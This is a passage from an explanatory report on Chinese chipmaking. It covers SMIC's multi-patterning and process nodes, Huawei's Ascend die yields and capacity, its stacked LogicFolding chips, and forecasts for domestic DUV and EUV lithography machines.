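Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls halves the spacing again. This technique, called self-aligned quadruple patterning, could in principle reduce the spacing to 20 nm. SMIC appears to use it for the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors. As Ahmad and Wagner reconstruct the process, ridges 128 nm apart become fins 32 nm apart.

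These methods produce only long parallel lines. To make a circuit, the foundry has to cut the lines in the right places, which takes more masks and exposures, and every cut has to align with the lines. Small errors in film thickness also carry through to the finished lines. In the Kirin 9030's finest wiring, the line widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

More passes also reduce output. A hypothetical machine that exposes 240 wafers an hour would complete only 80 an hour on a layer that needs three exposures. To keep the same output, the foundry would need three times as many lithography machines for that layer, and more deposition and etching machines. Each pass can also ruin some dies. If every extra pass spoiled 1% of the dies, 30 extra passes would leave 74% of them working.

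### SMIC's process nodes

SMIC was shipping chips on its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which returned Huawei to making its own phone processors after it lost access to TSMC. N+3 arrived in 2025 with the Kirin 9030, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 and 960 to use N+3 too.

The usual measure of a manufacturing process is transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Density depends mainly on the size of a standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a die. A cell's height and the spacing of its transistor gates give a good estimate of its area.

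| Process | First chip or status | Cell height (nm) | Gate spacing (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | 252 | 63 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | 228 | 57 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | Estimate | 198 | 54 | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 | Estimate | 170 | 53 | 164 |
| TSMC N6 | In production | 240 | 57 | 108 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia's Rubin | – | – | 224 |

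The N3P figure is from Epoch AI. The rest are from the teardown, except N+2's density, which is N+3's density scaled by cell area.

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, even though TSMC had EUV machines for N6 and SMIC had none. But SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wiring, while N6 needs only double patterning. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, by the rival teardown company TechInsights, also found that N+3 falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

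N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, even though its 32.5 nm wire spacing is about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors. The spacing of one wiring layer does not determine how many transistors fit on a die. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* mistakenly presents the tighter spacing as a 10% lead in transistor density.

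A chip can also be as dense as those made on an older TSMC process and still use far more energy than current chips. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 does on 4.5 watts. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design and part from SMIC's process. The part that comes from the process also raises electricity costs for AI data centres that use SMIC-made chips.

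SMIC has published no roadmap for N+4 and N+5, so the table shows what appears possible with DUV, based on the teardown. For N+4, SMIC would have to shrink the wiring, which would require quadruple patterning on one or two more layers. For N+5, it would probably have to move the power connections to the back of the wafer, which involves thinning the wafer and aligning new patterns to the circuits on the front. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to use N+4 in 2028. By then TSMC should be making chips on its 1.6 nm-class process, which would keep its density at about twice SMIC's.

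### Why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller

Tiny defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If the average number of defects per square millimetre is D, a die of area A has on average A × D of them. The chance that it has none, and works, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI uses the example of the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. That implies a defect density (D) of 0.0026 per mm², or roughly one defect in every four square centimetres. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. The wafer counts use a standard approximation for a 300 mm wafer.

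| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Both the 910C and the 950 use two logic dies, so a wafer would supply seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. Even after accounting for the smaller amount of silicon in each 950, the smaller dies give about twice as much working silicon per wafer. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies on a more mature process, where large dies were less of a problem. Once Huawei had to rely on SMIC, smaller dies made sense. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same approach, small dies joined by advanced packaging, as a way for Chinese AI chip companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

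These percentages depend on the assumption that 70% of the phone dies work. If 80% work, the 950's die yields 52%, and if only half work, it yields 13%. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield because it counts every die with a defect as unusable, while designers can include spare computing cores and switch off broken ones.

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside accounts of them are mostly negative. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, cites people familiar with the matter who called yields "underwhelming" but said Huawei had improved output over the summer. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its tightly spaced wiring.

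### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative and concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take 2.14 million dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, that is about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even at the pessimistic 13% yield, the share would be only about 16%. Packaging failures would increase the number of wafers needed, but the share would still be small.

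*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's chip companies than their ability to design chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity and raising its prices. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older kinds of chips, so it does not show how full the advanced lines are.

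Both accounts could be right if Huawei gets the wafers it needs while smaller designers wait. Phone processors are made on the same lines. At 321 working dies per wafer, making 50 million a year would take about 13,000 wafers a month, several times what the Ascend 950 needs. Patel and colleagues noted that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because small phone dies were better business. Huawei could make fewer phone chips if it wanted more AI chips. Xiaomi and Oppo still had their phone processors made at TSMC in 2025, so SMIC didn't have to meet that demand.

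Huawei is building its own chip plants and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, by SemiAnalysis's count. Some reports suggest that these plants could together exceed SMIC's output in 2026. SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it is doing so at the government's direction rather than by choice. If other companies can run these processes, controls aimed at SMIC alone will achieve less.

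Epoch AI thinks the shortage could shift from memory to SMIC's logic wafers if China gets much more memory, or if Huawei designs chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory.

### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US rules cut it off in 2020. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company, in breach of US export controls. Patel and colleagues put the total number of Ascend dies Huawei obtained from TSMC at more than 2.9 million.

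A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so the stock was enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which together used about 1.46 million dies. SMIC supplied some of these dies, but Huawei would have shipped far fewer chips without the Taiwanese ones.

Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. In Epoch AI's production model, Huawei uses up its remaining foreign wafers during 2026, and the last of them go into the 910C. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories for Ascend dies unless it finds another way to have them made at TSMC.

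The stock of dies also makes Huawei's production plans hard to interpret. The Bloomberg story reported a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, but that figure included dies already in storage, so it is unclear how many SMIC would make. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips, which would require about 3 million dies, nearly twice the number in the reported plan.

TSMC may also have helped in less visible ways. Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switch chips and server processors. Every wafer TSMC processed for those chips would have left SMIC with one more for AI chips.

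### LogicFolding

Even with N+5, SMIC would be well short of the transistor density TSMC already offers. Huawei therefore wants to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a circuit between two dies, and the factory joins them face to face so that they work as one. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit in each square millimetre of chip area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die.

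The factory joins the dies by hybrid bonding, which *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He Tingbo, 2026) explains. The factory places two wafers face to face, each with copper pads set in a layer of oxide, and applies slight pressure and heat. The oxide surfaces bond to each other, and the copper pads expand until they fuse. The process uses no solder, so the pads can be very small. In some of today's most advanced stacked logic chips, the connections are about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei has reached 1.5 micrometres, which fits about 44 times as many connections into the same area.

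Huawei unveiled the first logic-folding product, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a tri-fold phone on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). The head of Huawei's semiconductor business said that, at the same performance as the Kirin 9030 Pro, the NPU (which runs AI models) used 66% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the fastest processor core 41% less. Density rose 55%, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

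The power savings are large, but shorter wires account for only part of them. The power a circuit uses while computing is

P = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, C is its capacitance (how much charge the wires and transistors take), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Huawei cut the NPU's frequency by 63% and its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Those two changes alone would reduce power by about 84%. The actual cut was 66%, so the new NPU must switch about twice as much capacitance in each cycle as the old one. It has four large cores, where its predecessor had one large and two small. Most of the saving therefore comes from spreading the work over more transistors and running them slowly. A flat chip could do the same if it had room for the extra cores.

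Huawei's density figures also depend on how it counts. It reports 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro, while the teardown, using a standard mix of cells, found 113 for the same process. For the new chip, Huawei gets 238 by counting the transistors in both dies but dividing by the area of one. The average over both dies is 119, which is lower than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155. LogicFolding saves space in the phone but uses more silicon. Counting the same way as Huawei, Ahmad and Wagner put AMD's stacked MI450X at 460 in 2026, well above the 295 they calculate for Huawei's 2031 target.

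It is also unclear how much logic the phone chip stacks. Huawei says it splits each of the main processing blocks between the two dies. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights show two dies of about 121 mm², one for logic and the other for cache, the small, fast memory close to a processor. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the design to a technique that AMD already uses to stack cache on processors.

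Some logic may still cross between the dies, since He says that Huawei folded only the paths that would gain most. But cache runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better. The phone chip shows that Huawei can bond two dies with very fine connections and sell the result. It is weaker evidence that Huawei can stack two layers of busy logic, which its plans for AI chips require.

### From phones to AI chips

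Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before using it in the Ascend line. Its first folded AI chip should be the Ascend 990, around 2030. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in 2028, in its Feynman generation, on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman would have nearly four times the transistor density of that year's Ascend.

An AI chip is much harder to cool than a phone processor. An Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one. Huawei's favourable results come from running the folded circuits slowly. At full speed, the NPU does 141% more work than its predecessor but also gives off more heat per square millimetre. That result matters more for AI chips, because they are expensive and operators want to run them near full speed. Huawei proposes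 placing hot circuits away from each other and near the surface where heat escapes.

The other difficulty is yield. Huawei bonds whole wafers, so it cannot choose which dies are paired, and a good die may be bonded to a bad one. With phone dies that yield 70%, 49% of the stacks have two good dies. With the 950's 400 mm² dies the share falls to about 12%, and with 800 mm² dies to under 2%, before any bonding failures. A factory can avoid this by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones onto a wafer, but He says that this method is less accurate, and LogicFolding needs very fine alignment. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) also lists warped wafers and unsuitable design software as problems, and mentions three to five more years of work.

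If Huawei succeeds, it could also stack memory on logic. Today, data enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the perimeter, so larger dies are harder to supply with data. Memory bonded above or below the logic could connect across the whole surface.

China can still buy most of the equipment for a two-layer stack. Epoch AI lists the main steps:

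| Step | Leading suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding two wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec (Germany) | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Etching vertical holes through silicon | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam's machines only |
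| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

TechSoda contradicts the second row, reporting that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that bond dies to wafers, and that this is one reason Huawei chose to bond whole wafers. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter, which suggests that at least some of Besi's products still reach China.

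The controls matter more for stacks of three or more dies, because these need many more holes through the silicon. Two dies can connect face to face, but a third has to connect through the back of one of them. Huawei's density target rises slowly to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two layers of its current logic could reach at most 310 million, so the jump probably depends on a third layer, denser cells or both.

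Chinese companies are working on replacements for the foreign machines. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Piotech also makes bonding equipment. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash storage chips.

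## How close is China to building its own lithography machines?

Chinese companies make some of the machines that bond dies and wafers, but lithography is their weakest area. A state-owned company in Shanghai began building immersion DUV machines in 2026 and planned to make about five that year, while ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year. The leading Chinese machine reportedly uses German lenses. China has an EUV prototype that produces light but has not made a chip. Until domestic machines work reliably in factories, China will keep making its advanced chips on equipment it bought from ASML.

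### What makes the machines hard to copy

A lithography machine shrinks the mask's pattern, usually to a quarter of its size, and projects it onto one rectangular area of the wafer at a time. The light source, the optics, the stages that carry the mask and wafer, and the measurement system all have to work together.

The light source in an immersion DUV machine is a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second at a wavelength of 193 nm. The wavelength must stay nearly constant, because a lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, which would blur the image. The energy of the pulses must also stay steady, or some lines will come out wider than others.

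The optics are mainly a tall column of very pure glass lenses. An error of a few nanometres in the shape of one surface can distort the pattern. The glass also warms and changes shape slightly as light passes through it, so the machine has to correct the image while it runs. The German company Zeiss makes these lenses for ASML.

The stages have to be fast and exact. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, or about one every 11 seconds. A 300 mm wafer needs more than 80 exposures even at the largest size, which leaves less than 0.14 seconds for each. In that time the stage must accelerate, scan the area at a steady speed and move to the next one.

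The measurement system maps the height of the wafer and finds alignment marks left by earlier layers. Overlay is the misalignment between two layers, and ASML's best immersion machines keep it to 2.5 nm. Overlay matters even more when a factory prints one layer in several passes, as SMIC does.

A company that can make every part of a lithography machine may still be unable to build a good one, because a small error in one part can spoil the work of the rest. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* describes lithography as a combination of optics, precision engineering, control systems and materials science. ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

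### The first Chinese immersion machines

On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion.

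Aishengna took in engineers from two earlier companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. SMEE, founded in 2002, was for many years the state's main lithography company. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, came out of the equipment maker SiCarrier. AI Futures Project describes SiCarrier as a spin-off from Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation with it. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng machine in 2025. Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and is probably building a version of the same design.

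The machine can reportedly make 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design to the NXT:1950i, an ASML model from the late 2000s. Neither Aishengna nor Yuliangsheng has published figures for speed or overlay, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

It also depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss, however, says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came out of used ASML machines, as some parts of China's EUV prototype reportedly did, the supply of used machines would limit production.

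Other critical parts come from Japan. According to Tom's Hardware, delays at Japanese suppliers held the 2026 plan to about five machines, and making 20 in 2027 would take a domestic parts industry that does not yet exist. Japan could also restrict exports of those parts. The light-sensitive coating is another weak point. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A factory with an entirely Chinese machine would therefore still need to import the coating.

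### From prototype to reliable production

A prototype lithography machine only has to print a usable pattern with the engineers who built it present. A factory then tests the machine on its own production line, often for a year or more, before accepting it. In volume production, the machine has to run day and night without ruining wafers. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase, quoted by The Straits Times, said yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs are what matter at that stage.

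| Stage | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | SMIC began testing one in 2025 | Produces light but has not exposed a wafer |
| Acceptance by a factory | Tests under way | Not begun |
| Reliable volume production | SMIC aims to use machines on production lines from 2027 | No date reported |

Accounts differ on how far the factory tests have progressed. The Information expected the first machines to reach SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT during 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that testing had begun. Reuters described the same programme as "mass-producing", which is too strong a term for five machines that still need more testing.

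SMEE's history is a reason for caution. It sold a DUV machine in the early 2010s but dropped it for lack of interest. A later model for 90 nm-class chips has had negligible sales, according to AI Futures Project, though Tom's Hardware lists it as in mass production in 2025. SMEE announced a 28 nm-capable immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has installed one. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a less advanced machine with an overlay error of 15 nm, six times ASML's figure. In a layer with 20 nm gaps printed in two passes, an error that large would leave some gaps only 5 nm wide.

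Chinese chipmakers had good reasons to avoid domestic lithography machines. An ASML machine produced more working chips per hour, and a bad lithography machine can spoil wafers that have already been through weeks of processing. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that rumours of earlier Chinese advances, including 5 nm capability, turned out to be false.

Unlike SMEE's effort, the present one has a large customer that wants it to succeed. According to the Financial Times report, Huawei invests in the lithography suppliers, helps them get their machines into factories and is testing Yuliangsheng's machine on its own lines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, called this "a project management role". Since the end of 2025, the government has also required at least half the equipment for new factory capacity to come from Chinese makers. SMIC therefore has reasons to help fix a poor domestic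 machine even when it would rather buy a Dutch one.

Even a few reliable machines could matter for AI chips. Suppose, as an invented example, a machine averages 100 exposed wafers an hour over a month, including time lost to repairs, and each finished wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. One machine could then support about 1,800 finished wafers a month. The previous section estimated that the Ascend 950 needed roughly 3,600 a month in 2026, so two such machines would be enough. Aishengna's machines may be much slower and may not align well enough for 7 nm-class chips. But comparing their numbers with ASML's 130 machines a year is a better way to judge the threat to ASML's business than their possible value to Huawei.

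### The EUV programme

EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, because air and glass absorb their 13.5 nm light. To produce the light, ASML's machines hit droplets of molten tin with a powerful laser about 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it, so about 2% remains after 11 reflections.

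In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had completed an EUV prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine nearly fills a factory floor, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), and can produce EUV light. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from it by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic.

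The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates it. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly take part. They built the prototype partly from components of older ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, earning bonuses when they succeed. Former ASML employees also work on the project, and people involved told Reuters that it would have been "nearly impossible" without them.

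It is easier to build one machine with these methods than to build many. ASML contractually bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. It owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which made its light sources. The Chinese team will eventually need domestic mirrors and lasers of the same quality. The companies that might make them lack the decades of commercial experience that Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf had when EUV work began.

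### Why the power of the light source matters

The coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of light before the pattern takes. A source with half the power needs twice as long to deliver it. The time for each wafer is therefore

time per wafer = handling time + (energy needed ÷ power reaching the wafer)

ASML's production light sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose a machine with that source spends 12 seconds exposing each wafer and another 8 seconds moving and measuring it. Only the light source changes in the table, while the optics, the coating and the 8 seconds stay the same.

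| Light source | Exposure time per wafer | Total time per wafer | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 watts, ASML | 12 seconds | 20 seconds | 180 |
| 100 watts | 72 seconds | 80 seconds | 45 |
| 15 watts | 480 seconds | 488 seconds | about 7 |

In this example, a factory would need 24 of the 15-watt machines to match one of ASML's, and each would need its own mirrors and stages. Less sensitive coatings would lower all three results.

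In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source with an output of just over 15 watts (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). The company, which grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, says that 90% of the components are domestic and that it needs three to five more years to bring the source to market. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main problems. Stability matters because a source that often stops leaves the rest of an expensive machine idle.

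Another Chinese team, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reported around 100 watts with a different method that uses an electrical discharge. A group led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, has reported a laser source that turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. A commercial source needs about 5.5%, so Lin's design would need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount of light. Comparing the Chinese sources with ASML's assumes that their power is measured at the same point in the machine.

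Researchers at Tsinghua are taking a more radical approach by trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference. It could supply far more power, but the project is at an early stage, and lithography would still require mirrors, masks and coatings.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) gives two explanations, both from scientists at South Korean universities, for why Chinese laboratories publicise machines that are so far from production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggested that China may want to persuade Washington that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money. These motives don't make the 15-watt figure false, but they do make the promised dates less reliable than the measurements.

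### The ASML machines China already has

AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Aishengna plans to produce about a ninth of that number in 2026 and less than half of it in 2027. China makes all its advanced chips on the imported machines. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive calls domestic lithography tools "still a blank spot" and says most Chinese production lines still run on ASML or Nikon equipment.

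ASML's lithography machines need regular maintenance because lasers wear out, lenses collect contamination, sensors drift, and software needs updates. ASML's engineers know how to diagnose these faults and have the right parts. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese factories have been preparing to manage without them by hiring third-party engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. A machine maintained this way might keep printing for years, but it could become slower and align layers less accurately, and multi-patterning leaves little room for error.

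Three governments control what China can still buy:

- The Netherlands, besides blocking EUV exports, has required a licence for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines since September 2023, and for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024.
- Japan, home to Nikon and the etching and deposition company Tokyo Electron, has required a licence for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.
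- The United States restricts exports of advanced American machines. Since October 2022 it has also required Americans to get a licence before they help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if the factory's equipment comes from another country.

Some Chinese factories can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning. But export controls have cut companies such as SMIC off from new ASML immersion machines, so SMIC's advanced lines must rely on machines it already has, machines it gets indirectly, or domestic ones. The rules restrict servicing less tightly than sales, but a bill before the US Congress would change that.

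China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. It fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce, which attributes the decline to export restrictions and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. Chinese companies had also bought heavily before the controls tightened, and ASML's sales elsewhere have grown. The drop does not mean Chinese machines have replaced Dutch ones, since Aishengna had barely started.

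ASML's shares fell 8% on the day of the first report of Chinese production. But Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reported that analysts saw no danger to the company's dominance unless the United States intervened. ASML's immersion machines cost nearly $90 million each, so a new export rule that ended its remaining Chinese orders would hurt it sooner than competition from Aishengna could.

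### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies do much better with other chipmaking machines. Chinese chip factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's target of 30%. Tom's Hardware breaks down the shares by type of equipment, citing China's semiconductor industry association.

| Type of equipment | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
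|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | more than 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

The lithography figure flatters Chinese makers, because most of those machines are for packaging or for older kinds of chips.

Etching and deposition machines treat the whole wafer at once and do not have to place a pattern. They still need very fine control of gas, heat and plasma, but factories buy them in large numbers, so a new maker has more chances to sell one and learn from its faults. Several foreign companies also compete to make them, so no single company holds the knowledge as ASML does in EUV. China's progress in etching and deposition helps make up for its old lithography machines, because multi-patterning needs many extra steps of both kinds.

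Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. It is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company and has started work on lithography. YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and TrendForce reports that it is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines. Buying Chinese machines does not entirely end the dependence on foreign suppliers, because many of them contain Western components.

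Inspection is harder because the tools have to find defects a few nanometres wide on a wafer 300 mm across, fast enough to keep up with production. Naura passed KLA, the American leader in inspection, in total sales, but by selling other kinds of equipment. A shortage of good inspection tools would also slow the work on lithography, because engineers have to measure overlay errors before they can correct them.

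People in the industry are less confident than the sales figures might suggest. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design software company Empyrean described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for national consolidation. Aishengna, a state company that combined rival lithography teams, looks like an attempt at that. The third phase of the state's chip investment fund, worth about $48 billion, lists lithography among its targets.

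### When could Chinese machines be ready?

Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines range from 2030 to the 2040s, partly because they refer to different milestones. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects "pre-commercial" machines by 2030. ASML had machines that fit that description in 2006, but its customers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. Even if Patel is right, China in 2030 could still be a decade away from using its own EUV machines to make chips in volume.

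| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Reuters' sources, December 2025 | – | First working chips by about 2030 |
| UBS, 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Wide commercial use at 7 nm in the mid-2030s | Wide commercial use at 5 nm in the late 2030s |

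Optimists point out that China can avoid ASML's mistakes. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin for its light source, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also study imported machines, hire people who built them and use stolen designs. (China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times.) The state will pay for work with no early prospect of profit, and AI systems can help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine needs.

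Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Huang knows the industry well, but Nvidia loses sales to American export controls, and predictions of fast Chinese progress support the case against those controls.

The Swiss bank UBS bases its forecast partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. It compares China's abilities to ASML's in about 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines were used to make chips in volume. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in about 2041. Patents record ideas, so they are weak evidence of whether a machine can run for a month without breaking down.

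AI Futures Project uses ASML's history more systematically to forecast China's progress. For DUV, it equates Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm-class production, and TSMC took 11 to put 7 nm chips into commercial production. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives a range of 2033 to 2036. For EUV, it equates the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips followed those machines by 12 to 14 years, so the forecast is 2037 to 2039. A second method counts from the start of each country's industry and gives wider ranges, 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2038 to 2044 for EUV.

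This method relies on only one company's experience, and matching a Chinese prototype to the wrong old ASML machine would shift every date. The forecast also came out before the news of Aishengna's production. That news doesn't change the forecast much, because it already expected a Chinese machine like the NXT:1950i by about 2027, and ASML took years to get from that model to one fit for 7 nm-class production.

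The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns the chipmakers that help develop the machines. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them "one team". Chinese chipmakers are younger and less experienced, so when a test wafer fails, they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused the fault. Export controls on other advanced equipment also limit how many good test wafers they can make. Sohail (2026) reports in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China's Commercial Chip Rise* that the head of Zeiss, which supplies ASML, doubts that low-yield multi-patterning on DUV machines can keep China competitive in the meantime.

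In an article about the five-year plan that runs to 2030, a group of leading Chinese academics and industry executives proposed more modest goals than some headlines suggest: a secure domestic supply chain for 28 nm chips, stable production at 14 nm, and a 7 nm trial line using only Chinese equipment. If China meets that schedule, domestic immersion machines could add to its output of AI chips in the early 2030s, near the early end of AI Futures Project's range.

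## Why is high-bandwidth memory the scarcest input?

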